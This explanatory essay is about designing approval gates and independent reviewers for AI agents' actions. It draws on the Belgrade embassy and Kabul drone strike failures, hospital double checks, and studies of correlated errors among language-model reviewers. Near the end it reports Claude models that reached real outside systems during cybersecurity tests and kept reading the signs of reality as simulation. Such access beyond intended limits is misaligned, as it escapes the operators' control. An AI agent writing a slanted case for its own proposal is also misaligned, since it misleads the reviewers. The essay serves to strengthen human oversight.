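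More AI may not make strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm rose when the technology arrived, though the timing alone doesn't prove that AI caused it. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what Congress should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its protections for civilians.

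An automatic comparison with a public map might well have found the school in Minab. But commanders had reportedly already ignored other warnings, and they could have ignored this one too. An approval gate therefore needs rules for what happens after a warning, as well as better ways to produce one.

### Putting a date and an origin on every fact

Suppose the agent that handles invoices proposes to pay a supplier $48,000. The gate could show the reviewer a table like this:

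| Fact | Origin | Last observed | Valid for | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The goods arrived | Warehouse scan | Yesterday | 30 days | Current |
| The supplier is still trading | Company register | Two months ago | 90 days | Current |
| The account belongs to the supplier | Form signed by the supplier | Seven years ago | Six months | Expired; payment blocked |

The gate's software should fill in this table from the original records, because an AI agent that writes its own summary can omit a date or get it wrong.

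"Last observed" means the last time someone checked the fact against the world. A record may carry other dates, such as the day a clerk typed in the account number or last opened the file. If someone last checked the number seven years ago, the observation is still seven years old, even if a clerk reread the form last month or copied the number into a new system. When the agent draws a conclusion from several facts, the conclusion is only as current as the least recently observed fact it depends on.

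The origin listed for a fact should be specific enough for the reviewer to open the source. "Supplier database" is too vague, because the database may have copied the number from the form, an email or another database. If nobody can trace a fact that the payment depends on, the gate should treat it as expired.

People who find an error also need a way to correct it. The analyst in 2019 recorded the change in a tool that target developers did not consult. In a company, a clerk might note in the email system that a supplier has changed banks, while the payment software keeps the old account. The gate should search every system where staff record such notes and show the reviewer any it could not reach. Its owner can test this by entering a harmless correction in each system and checking whether it appears at the gate.

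### Letting facts expire

How soon a fact should be rechecked depends on how often such facts change and how much harm an error would do. Suppose 2 percent of a company's suppliers change their bank account each year. After seven years without a check, about 13 percent of the records would be wrong (1 − 0.98⁷ ≈ 0.13). If the company will accept a 1 percent chance of error on large payments, it needs to check each account about every six months. It can estimate the real rate of change by rechecking a random sample of old records.

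Some events should invalidate a fact immediately. If a supplier merges with another business or writes to say it has moved, the company paying it should check the supplier's account again, even if somebody confirmed it last week.

Once a necessary fact expires, the gate blocks the action until someone checks the fact again. The team that wants the payment made should not be able to extend the validity period on its own. If delay could also do harm, the emergency route can allow a temporary step during the check.

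Expiry dates cause problems when many facts expire together. A company that leaves its supplier records alone for years and then has to pay everyone before a holiday will find thousands of payments blocked on the same day. Managers will then want to switch off the rule. Something similar may have happened with the Iranian target list, which went unchecked for years until commanders needed it in a hurry. The company can avoid this by rechecking some records every week, starting with those where a mistake would do the most harm. It should also recheck records before any expected rush.

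### Making a fresh check outside the proposer's data

A fresh check has to use sources other than the data behind the proposal. Anyone who reread the target file for Minab would have found the same label. The school's website and the directory entry came from people who knew what the building was.

A finance officer could check a supplier's bank account by phoning the supplier on the number in the original contract, rather than the number on the invoice, because the invoice is part of what the officer is checking. If an agent proposes to delete a database that the company's inventory lists as unused, the gate could check the log of recent connections. The inventory may be a year out of date, and the log may show that 200 customers used the database that morning.

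Outside sources can be wrong too. For example, a public map may show a school that closed years ago. If an outside source conflicts with the proposer's records, the action should stop and a person should find out which is right. Agreement between them is weaker evidence if the outside source copied its information from those records.

These checks take time. A phone call before a first payment of $48,000 is easy to justify, but a call before every $20 order of printer paper would waste staff time.

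### Overriding a warning with a signed reason

Sometimes an action can't wait for a fresh check, so a gate should let someone override its warning. That person should have more authority than the usual approver and come from outside the team that wants the action. For the supplier payment, that might be the head of finance. The software should show this person which fact has expired, how old it is and what could happen if it is wrong.

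The person then signs a reason explaining why this particular payment can't wait for a phone call and what other evidence suggests that the account is still correct. "Urgent" or "expediency" is not enough. The override should cover only that payment, so the fact stays expired for the next one. Anyone who reviews the payment later should see both the warning and the reason.

For some actions, the company should not allow an override. There is rarely a good reason to skip a ten-minute check when a mistake would be severe and permanent. An internet search for the school in Minab, for example, would have taken less than ten minutes.

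A signature doesn't guarantee careful thought. Commanders under pressure to supply targets might have signed for the whole list, and someone who has to sign hundreds of overrides in one night will soon stop reading them. The software should therefore require a separate signature for each high-risk action. If there are too many to sign individually, the company should postpone some or bring in more people to do the checks.

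Someone should later check whether the facts behind each override were true. If the company overrode 200 warnings about old bank account details and all 200 were correct, it may be able to lengthen the period before such details expire. If five were wrong, it should stop allowing overrides for that kind of payment until it knows why the people who signed believed the details were right.

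## Making reviewers independent of one another

Adding another reviewer after a strike like the one in Minab does little good if the new reviewer works from the same records as the others. In 1999, several groups of US officials reviewed a target in Belgrade, and none noticed that the building was the Chinese embassy.

### How the embassy passed every review

In the spring of 1999, NATO was bombing Yugoslavia over its repression in Kosovo, and the US military was looking for more targets. CIA officers proposed the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for Yugoslav forces. The CIA did not normally put together a complete target file by itself and had no written procedure for doing so. It also had only a street address for the headquarters, and the military needed coordinates.

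In *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, his testimony to a House committee as director of the CIA, Tenet (1999) described how an officer worked out the directorate's position. The officer had two local maps, from 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None showed the directorate, and none had the embassy at the site it had moved to in 1996. The officer therefore estimated the position with techniques that soldiers learn for locating distant points. A committee member referred to "parallel street numbering", which suggests that the officer also compared house numbers on neighbouring streets. These methods are too rough for aiming a bomb. The building the officer marked was the Chinese embassy, about 300 metres from the directorate.

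The CIA held three meetings on the proposal, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. Nothing in the file sent to the military indicated that the location was an estimate, and staff at European Command, the US headquarters for the region, took it as fact. Tenet said reviewers on the Joint Staff in Washington did the same, but John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, told the hearing that the Washington review never took place.

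Staff did check the coordinates against a database, but a mapping analyst had entered the target's details there, so they were in effect comparing the coordinates with a copy. Tenet called the process "circular". Other staff looked for embassies, hospitals and similar places near the target. Every database still listed the embassy at its old address, four miles away, so they found nothing of concern. Planners did notice a sports facility nearby and chose to attack at midnight, when it would be empty.

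Hamre said that the approval stage covered whether the target was legitimate, how much it mattered and how to limit the damage, but not normally whether the coordinates were right. Many people signed off on the strike, and none of them checked the coordinates, which were wrong. Tenet said everybody "assumed that there would be another check someplace else". He added that he would have approved the file himself.

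Some US officials knew where the embassy was because they had been there, and a 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address. Nobody consulted those officials or copied the address into the database. Tenet thought critics made too much of the outdated 1997 map, since city maps soon go out of date and reviewers relied mainly on the databases.

One officer came close to uncovering the mistake. He had no part in choosing the target and heard about it by chance, but he remembered reading that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May he phoned an officer at the task force in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found more evidence that he was right, but couldn't pass it on before leaving for a training course. When he came back on 7 May, he learned that the building was on the list for that night. A second officer in Naples told him that the aircraft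 was already on its way. The staff there understood the first officer to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but still belonged to the directorate. Hamre said that the staff had the authority to stop the strike but saw no reason to use it.

The bombing killed three Chinese people. Dejevsky (2000), in *CIA sacks officer over China embassy bombing*, reported that in April 2000 the CIA dismissed one officer, disciplined six others, and commended the man who had raised doubts. That man was on loan from another agency and knew Belgrade personally. Swan (2000) of Voice of America reported that the disciplined employees could not receive a raise or promotion for a year.

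China has never fully accepted that the bombing was a mistake. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs said in *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) that the embassy had "unmistakable symbols", whereas Tenet said satellite images showed no flags or clear markings. The account of the reviews comes from US officials, though it reflects badly on them. If it is right, the person best placed to catch the error had knowledge from outside the target file and no formal role in the approval chain.

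### Calculating the effect of shared errors

Suppose each of three reviewers misses 10% of harmful proposals. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.1% of harmful proposals (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). This calculation makes long approval chains look very safe.

Now suppose that a fifth of each reviewer's misses have a cause that affects all three, such as an old address in a database. If *m* is each reviewer's miss rate, *s* is the shared fraction of those misses and *n* is the number of reviewers, then:

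chain miss rate ≈ *s* × *m* + ((1 − *s*) × *m*)ⁿ

With three reviewers, the total miss rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + (0.8 × 0.1)³, or about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the rate for independent reviewers. The first term covers proposals that all the reviewers miss for the same reason, and the second covers proposals that each reviewer misses for a separate reason. A fourth reviewer reduces only the second term, so the total falls to about 2.00%.

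| Reviewers, each missing 10% | No shared misses | A tenth shared | A fifth shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.81% | 2.64% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.07% | 2.05% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% | 2.00% |

Two reviewers who share a tenth of their misses catch more errors than four who share a fifth. Once a chain has two or three reviewers, giving one of them a different source of information usually helps more than adding another reviewer.

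The formula is an approximation. It assumes that any shared cause of error misleads every reviewer and that each reviewer examines the fact in question. At Belgrade, the lawyers, planners and damage analysts asked different questions, so the number of sign-offs did not show how many people had checked the location.

An organisation can estimate the shared fraction with a seeded test, in which each reviewer separately judges the same harmful proposals. If three reviewers each miss 10 out of 100 and their errors are independent, it is unlikely that all three will miss even one of the same proposals. If all three miss the same two, the shared fraction is about a fifth, or two of each reviewer's ten misses. Two cases are too few for a firm estimate, so the organisation would need to combine several tests.

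### When extra reviewers reduce effort

The formula also assumes that people check as carefully with colleagues as they do alone, but they may not if each expects someone else to catch the error. Suppose one careful reviewer misses 10% of harmful proposals, while three reviewers who relax each miss 30%, with a fifth of those misses shared. Together, the three miss about 7%, which is still slightly better. But they do worse than the careful reviewer once each misses more than about 37%, and at 50% they let through about 16%. Effort has to drop a long way before three reviewers are worse than one, but a much smaller drop removes most of the benefit.

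The political scientist Scott Sagan raised this problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when experts were urging the United States to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* he argued that more guards could make a site less secure in three ways. The first was "common mode error", another name for shared-cause failure. The second was "social shirking", in which guards leave the work to one another. The third was "overcompensation", in which people take more risks because they feel protected, as a manager might by storing more dangerous material at a well-guarded site.

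In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan ran a computer simulation of adding guards to a simplified security system. The results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common mode error. A simulation can show that these mechanisms could make security worse, but not how often they do at real sites.

Experiments on automation bias provide more direct evidence. Skitka's *Automation* describes one, run with Kathleen Mosier of NASA, that tested whether a second person helps. The researchers assigned 144 students to 48 two-person crews and 48 one-person crews on a simulated flight task. A computer aid announced most events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions six times. The gauges and map on the screen were always right, and the students knew it.

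On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not significantly change either number. If two people each missed about 31% of the events independently, both would miss any given event only about 10% of the time.

The second student, however, was only a part-time reviewer. The "co-pilot" had 75 multiplication problems to work through while helping to watch the screen, and only the "pilot" could press the buttons. A manager who approves AI actions between meetings may be in a similar position. A companion study at NASA found the same kinds of errors in two-person crews of pilots, but had no one-person crews for comparison.

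Skitka also cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watched a computer screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. Psychologists call this tendency to put in less effort as a member of a group "social loafing".

### What double checks achieve in hospitals

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dangerous drug before one of them gives it to a patient. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) compared single and double checks in a simulated emergency. The results are reported in *Independent Double Checks*, by the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US patient-safety organisation. Nurses checking alone noticed the wrong vial 54% of the time, while pairs always noticed it. For a wrong dose, the figures were 9% and 33%.

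Two independent nurses with those individual success rates would catch the wrong vial about 79% of the time and the wrong dose about 17% of the time. The pairs did better, perhaps because they talked to each other or took unusual care. But they still missed two-thirds of the dosing errors, so adding a second person is no substitute for making a difficult error easier to see.

Results from ordinary wards are less encouraging. Westbrook and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, had observers watch 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses did some kind of double check for more than nine in ten, but only 36 checks (1%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse told the second something that could influence the answer.

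These required checks brought no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the result was consistent with anything from a 35% reduction to a 21% increase. When nurses chose to do a double check that the rules did not require, the odds were 29% lower. They may have done so when something already looked wrong, or careful nurses may have been more likely to ask for help. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

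Koyama, Maddox and Li (2020) reviewed 13 studies of double-checking, only three of them high-quality. One of the three showed fewer errors, and none of the 13 showed a difference in harm to patients. This is weak support for a common practice, but we can learn little about independent checks from most of this research because hospitals rarely carry them out.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* gives fairly clear reasons why a second check may not be independent. Researchers observed and interviewed staff on children's wards and found that nurses were short of time and often saw the second check as unnecessary. The researchers called the process "performative at best". One nurse said of a familiar dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Someone approving the same supplier's payment every week could easily think the same.

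ISMP still recommends independent double checks, but only for a few high-risk tasks. In one set of trials ISMP cites, these checks caught 95% of the errors researchers planted in drug carts and orders. ISMP also warns hospitals against using a second signature to make up for a badly designed system.

### AI models that share mistakes

To save staff time, a company might have a second AI model review the first one's proposals. Even if the second model comes from a different developer, it could make many of the same mistakes, because developers train their models on similar material in similar ways.

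*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one dataset of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. In another dataset of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

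Models from the same company shared more errors, but more accurate models also tended to agree when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies. A buyer who picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get less variety than the buyer expects. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

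Kim and colleagues also tested models as judges of other models' answers. A judge usually overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistakes. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the judge. An AI reviewer could likewise approve a harmful payment if it shares the mistaken assumption behind the proposal.

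Newer models still tend to make the same mistakes as one another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Because a majority vote can overrule the one correct objection, a gate for dangerous actions should stop the action when any reviewer objects and send the disagreement to a person. This will also stop more good proposals, which is another reason to keep the number of reviewers small.

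*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasting when it compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 1 means that errors rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means no linear relationship. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but those come from other research, so the gap may partly reflect different questions.

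A company can't use any of these percentages directly in the formula for an approval chain. The 60% figure, for instance, counts only questions that both models got wrong, while the formula uses the share of each reviewer's misses that has a common cause. Reviewing a payment is also different from taking a quiz. The company should test its own pair of models on the kinds of proposals they will review and count how often both approve the same harmful one.

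An organization that tests whether its AI reviewers are independent should repeat each test. A model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so a single run could make two models look more independent than they are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) ran every model five times on each question from a difficult test and compared all the pairs of runs.

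### Building independence into an approval gate

Suppose an AI agent proposes to send $48,000 to a supplier's new bank account. The most dangerous error is a wrong account number, so the number should get two separate checks. Other facts, such as whether the goods arrived, may need only one.

**Separate data.** Pfeiffer (2020) defines a check as a comparison of information from two or more different sources. By that definition, comparing the Belgrade coordinates with an entry for the same target was not a check. For the payment, one reviewer could phone the supplier on the number in the contract, and another could ask the bank whether the account is in the supplier's name.

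People with first-hand knowledge are another source of independent checks. After the Belgrade embassy bombing, Tenet wanted officials who knew a city to sign off on what a satellite image showed. Hamre replied that this would be hard in a big war, recalling that the military had processed 2,000 strikes a night in the 1991 Gulf War, but he agreed that such people should help compile the no-strike list. A company could likewise have the employee who works with a supplier confirm the supplier's details when they are first recorded, and consult that employee again only about large or unusual payments.

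**Separate tools.** Reviewers with different data can still make the same error if they read it on the same faulty screen. ISMP Canada explains that double checks work best against one person's mental slips, such as a miscalculation. If a poor display makes a decimal point hard to see, both people are likely to misread it. In the payment example, the bank's own website could be the second tool. If an AI model does one check, the other could be a simple program that compares the account number with the one the supplier confirmed. The program can't assess whether the payment makes sense, but it won't make the same errors of interpretation as a language model.

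A reviewer whose boss wants the payment made has a reason to approve it, so at least one reviewer should report to someone else, such as the head of internal audit. ISMP lists deference to authority and too much trust in a colleague among the common reasons double checks fail. But separate bosses can't make up for shared data. The same file misled European Command and the CIA, even though they had different chains of command.

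Each reviewer should record a decision and a reason before seeing anyone else's. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) gives the example of a nurse who tells a colleague how much insulin is in a syringe before asking them to check it, so the colleague knows what answer to expect. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse work from the original order and finish before looking at the first nurse's check. In a 2016 study that ISMP cites, three-quarters of practitioners preferred to do the check together, so an organisation will probably have to explain why it wants reviewers to work separately.

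The gate's software can enforce this. It can leave the account number blank and require each reviewer to enter the number they got from the supplier or the bank, instead of showing the number with a "Confirm" button. It should hide each reviewer's decision, including any AI model's, until everyone has answered. Reviewers can then discuss their answers, and the software should keep the original ones if anyone changes their mind.

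The gate should also assign each reviewer a specific fact to check. In a simulation that ISMP cites, a second nurse with a general checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, while one whose checklist specifically included checking the patient's identity caught 80%. "Confirm that this account belongs to the supplier" is a better instruction than "Review this payment", and it makes it harder for a reviewer to assume that someone else has made that judgment.

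## Making reviewers look for evidence against the proposal

Separate reviewers with good information can still approve a mistake if they all look for signs that the proposal is right. On 29 August 2021, a US strike team watched one car in Kabul for eight hours on live drone video. The driver was an aid worker running errands, but the longer the team watched, the more convinced it became that he was about to attack the airport.

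### Eight hours behind a white Corolla

The United States was about to leave Afghanistan. On 26 August, a suicide bomber from ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State, had killed 13 US service members and about 170 Afghans at the gate of Kabul airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, then head of U.S. Central Command, said at a briefing that more than 60 pieces of intelligence about new attacks arrived in the 36 hours before the strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Some conflicted with others, and a white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly.

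Analysts had also matched the intelligence to a compound, and up to six Reaper drones were watching it when a white Corolla stopped there at 8:52 a.m. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid group. The building was most likely his boss's home, according to the NZ Herald, and Ahmadi had come to collect a laptop. The drones followed him for the rest of the day.

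The New York Times later sued for Central Command's first investigation and obtained 66 pages of it, which Khan (2023), in *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul*, describes. Those pages and McKenzie's timeline show how the team interpreted an ordinary working day:

| Time | On the video | The team's reading | The likely truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men take a bag from a third at the compound | Contact with ISIS-K | Ahmadi collecting a laptop |
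| 11:19 a.m. | Men unload bags and jugs at another building | A match for a report that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | Staff at the aid group's office |
| By 3:47 p.m. | Men load the car with care | Explosives | Water for Ahmadi's family |
| All day | An "erratic route" | Avoiding security cameras | Errands, and lifts for colleagues |
| 4:51 p.m. | A man approaches the car in a courtyard | A co-conspirator | Ahmadi's cousin, at the family home |

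Kaufman and Liebermann reported in *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians* that the bag seemed important because the airport bomber had carried explosives in a computer bag. One official told investigators that the people in the courtyard seemed to be part of the plot largely because someone shut the gate behind the car and someone was running.

The courtyard was about three kilometres from the airport, the closest the car had come all day. The rules required "reasonable certainty" that the target was legitimate and that no civilians would be hurt. The commander of the strike cell in Qatar thought both conditions were met, and that a parked car was safer to hit than one in traffic. Major General Christopher Donahue, the ground commander at the airport, asked several questions and agreed. One person told investigators that, based on new intelligence, the attack was by then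 not expected until the next day, but the team worried about losing the car.

The missile hit at 4:53 p.m. The team had watched the car for eight hours but had only a few minutes to look at the courtyard, where it noticed one man besides the driver. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, later found that the video showed a child two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious", according to Stars and Stripes. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* reports that two children and four adults were visible nine seconds before the launch. The CIA warned that children might be there, but the missile was already in the air, according to Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand's *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*.

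The strike killed three men and seven children. CIVIC (2021), an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, three of his children, his cousin Naser, and five other children aged two to seven.

### How the official account changed

The team took the large fireball as further evidence that the car had carried explosives. The next day, at a briefing that CNN (2021) broadcast, a general on the Joint Staff called the car "an imminent ISIS-K threat" and pointed to "significant secondary explosions". On 1 September General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike".

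Within three hours, analysts had gone through the video frame by frame and concluded that the strike had killed three children. An officer told two senior commanders in Afghanistan. Six of nine witnesses said they had learned straight after the strike that civilians might be dead, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. Central Command nevertheless said that day it had "no indications" of civilian casualties, and later said explosives in the car might have caused some.

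The New York Times published an investigation on 10 September, based on video and interviews with Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues. A week later McKenzie called the strike a "tragic mistake" and said the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank.

The original intelligence may have been nearly right. The next day, militants fired rockets at the airport from a spot about 200 metres from the suspected compound, and Times journalists identified the launch vehicle as a white Toyota. This evidence suggests that the analysts connected good intelligence with the wrong house and then with the wrong car. Janes quotes the inspector general as saying much the same, that there was no reason to question the intelligence but that its "correlation" to a specific house and car had probably broken down.

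### What the inspector general found

Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of them directly involved in the strike. His report is secret, but a one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), blames "execution errors combined with confirmation bias and communication breakdowns". Said found no violation of the law of war and did not recommend punishing anyone. Steven Kwon, the president of the aid group, questioned how that could be.

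The inspector general recommended that strike teams have procedures to counter confirmation bias, share information more widely during an operation, and review how they check for civilians. To counter confirmation bias, he wanted a "red team", someone in the room whose job is to question how colleagues interpret what they see. A defence official told the Associated Press that better communication might have raised more doubts but may not have prevented the strike (*Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*, 2021).

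In 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general produced a separate evaluation, which is also classified. That August the Pentagon announced a plan that included training on mental biases and new teams to assess civilian harm.

### Weak signs that seemed to add up

Critics say the problem began with the evidence. Just Security points out that the Corolla is the most common car in Afghanistan and that people fill water bottles in a city with an unreliable water supply. The strike team also didn't know that one of Ahmadi's stops was the office of a US aid group. The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* says the evidence for such strikes is often "razor thin". If the critics are right, a devil's advocate in the strike cell would not have fixed the underlying problem, which was that the team gave these signs too much weight.

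The inspector general said the team's conclusion was wrong but "not unreasonable". He said classified details also linked Ahmadi's car to the plot, and he warned against generalising from an unusual strike. Outsiders can't check those details, but the public ones are very weak, and McKenzie himself relied on their "cumulative force".

Weak signs can appear to add up to strong evidence when analysts overrate each one. Suppose one in a hundred cars stopping at the compound belongs to the attackers, and each later observation, such as a man carrying a bag, is 1.2 times as likely for the attackers' car as for an ordinary one. Ten such observations multiply the odds by 1.2¹⁰, or about 6, so the probability rises from 1% to about 6%. If analysts treat each observation as twice as likely for the attackers' car, they multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and reach 91%.

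These numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that the observations are independent. But modestly exaggerating each sign is enough to make a driver who is probably innocent look like a near-certain attacker. Watching for longer makes the error worse because there are more signs to exaggerate.

The same thing has happened in other strikes. Airwars (2023) compared the Kabul file with declassified reports on the war against the Islamic State. In Raqqa in 2016, coalition forces observed a building for six hours and wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests. The resulting strike killed at least seven civilians. In Ramadi in 2015, a team saw someone dragging "an unknown heavy object", which turned out to be a child.

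### How one label shapes the next

In Kabul, analysts based each judgment on the previous one. Because they believed the compound belonged to ISIS-K, they suspected the car that stopped there. That suspicion made its cargo look like explosives and its route look evasive. They then took a man who spoke to the driver for a co-conspirator, and the fireball for confirmation. Said told reporters that nobody he asked to explain a decision gave him an illogical answer. This is plausible, because most of the decisions made sense if the previous one was right.

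Suppose the analysts in the calculation pass their 91% to a second reviewer, who looks at the same ten observations and correctly treats each as only 1.2 times as likely if the car is the attackers'. Starting from 91%, the reviewer arrives at about 98%. The estimate rises because the reviewer has counted evidence that the 91% already included. If the reviewer had started from 1%, the result would have been 6%.

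This differs from the error in Belgrade, where reviewers relied on the same wrong record. The Kabul video was accurate and live, and a new viewer could have interpreted it correctly. But someone who first hears "we've been following the bomber since nine" will probably see a bomber. Donahue's questions may have been good, but the people answering them already believed the car was a threat.

To break such a chain, a reviewer has to go back to the first judgment. In Kabul, the most useful question late in the afternoon was probably "How do we know this is the right house?" Asking about the latest box in the trunk would only have added another weak sign.

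### Giving someone the job of objecting

Suppose an AI security agent proposes to lock an employee's account and erase her laptop because she seems to be stealing data. She had looked at job advertisements that week, then downloaded 4,000 files at 11 p.m. and copied some to a portable drive. A company following the inspector general's advice would have one reviewer argue that she is innocent.

Experiments suggest that appointing a devil's advocate helps less than one might hope. In *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three, who could choose what further information to read about a decision. Groups that agree tend to pick information supporting their favourite option, and real disagreement among members reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. In *Improving decision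 making by means of dissent* (2001), Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think up more support for their original view. After hearing someone play the role, people may feel that they have already dealt with the other side.

Assigned dissent still has some value. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions with a critique from a devil's advocate than with an expert's recommendation alone. Most of these experiments took place in classrooms and offices, so they provide little evidence about a strike cell.

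A company should therefore look for a reviewer who really has doubts. If reviewers record their answers separately, as the previous section recommends, the company can ask the least convinced one to speak first. When everybody agrees, assigning someone to object is better than having no objector. An objector who can only argue is easy to ignore, so that person needs access to the original logs and the authority to hold the action until someone answers a specific question, such as whether the employee's manager had asked for the files.

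### Writing down an innocent explanation

Another remedy is to have each reviewer write the best innocent explanation before deciding. For the employee, it might be that she is preparing for an audit and will be working on a train. The reviewer then estimates how likely each observation would be if that explanation were true. Late downloads and a portable drive fit both the innocent explanation and the suspected wrongdoing, so they should count for little. Renaming the files to look like holiday photographs would be much harder to explain innocently.

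Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested a similar idea in *Considering the opposite* (1984). People with firm views on the death penalty usually rate a study more highly when it supports them. Telling participants to be fair and unbiased did little to reduce this bias. Telling them to ask themselves whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite reduced it more.

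More elaborate methods have a weaker record. Intelligence agencies teach one called "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which an analyst lists several explanations and scores each piece of evidence against all of them. Mandeep Dhami, Ian Belton and David Mandel tested it on 50 intelligence analysts in 2019. They found mixed evidence that it reduced confirmation bias and signs that it could make judgments less consistent. Analysts trained in the method also skipped some of its steps. One short question that reviewers answer seriously is probably better than a long form that they rush through.

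The alternative explanation has to be specific enough to check. "This could be innocent" is true of almost anything, but a reviewer can check "she is preparing for Thursday's audit" with one phone call.

### Deciding beforehand what would cancel the action

Before they see the evidence, reviewers can also list the observations that would cancel the action. For a strike on a suspected car bomb in a city, the list might include a child near the car, a stop at an aid group's office, and new intelligence that the attack is no longer imminent. All three occurred in Kabul. Such a list is easier to write with hindsight, but reviewers could have written this one without knowing anything about Ahmadi.

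The main reason to write the list early is that people adjust their standards to fit the conclusion they want. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen asked people to choose between a male and a female applicant for a stereotypically male or female job. Participants tended to favour whichever qualifications the applicant of the expected sex had. When they committed to the criteria before learning the applicants' sex, the discrimination disappeared. Hiring is very different from a drone strike or a data theft, so this is only indirect evidence for cancelling conditions.

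Someone must look for each condition that would cancel the action. The strike team believed there were no children in the courtyard, but the inspector general said one had to be really looking to see the child on the video. Just Security asks why the team had nobody trained to do that. A gate should therefore accept three answers for each condition: "found", which cancels the action; "looked for and not found"; and "not checked", which blocks the action until someone has looked.

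The company could bar the agent from erasing a laptop if the employee uses the files every week, if her manager approved the download, or if the laptop holds the only copy of someone's work. The list of conditions should be short, and the proposer shouldn't be able to change it once a case is open. If the list blocks many actions that later prove justified, the company should revise it between cases.

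### Hiding the proposer's conclusion

A reviewer who isn't told what others suspect can't start from their suspicion. In Kabul, an analyst who had not followed the car or heard that the men might be loading a bomb could have watched them and described what they were carrying. A description such as "containers, possibly water" would have been useful.

In forensic science, a label can change how experts judge the same evidence. In *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications* (2006), Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave five fingerprint experts pairs of prints they had each matched years earlier, but told them that the prints came from a notorious case of mistaken identification. Four of the five changed their earlier judgment. The sample was very small, but those who contradicted themselves were experienced professionals.

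Reviewers do sometimes need the context, because whether 4,000 downloads are suspicious depends partly on the employee's job. The gate can show the evidence in two steps, starting with the raw events, and the reviewer records what they suggest. The gate then shows the agent's conclusion, and the reviewer may change the answer, with both versions on record. If reviewers often switch to agree with the agent, the company should find out whether they learned a new fact or only the agent's opinion.

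### When an AI writes the justification

An AI agent usually writes the case for its own proposal, so it chooses which facts to include, how to order them and how to label the pattern. "Departing employee is exfiltrating confidential files" and "Employee copied files she has access to" could describe the same events, but they lead a reviewer to look for different things. A colleague's uncertainty can show in a hesitant or muddled memo, but a language model can write a smooth account of a weak case.

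A model can also mislead itself over a long task. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In the most serious case, the model saw many signs that its surroundings were real but kept explaining them as parts of a realistic simulation.

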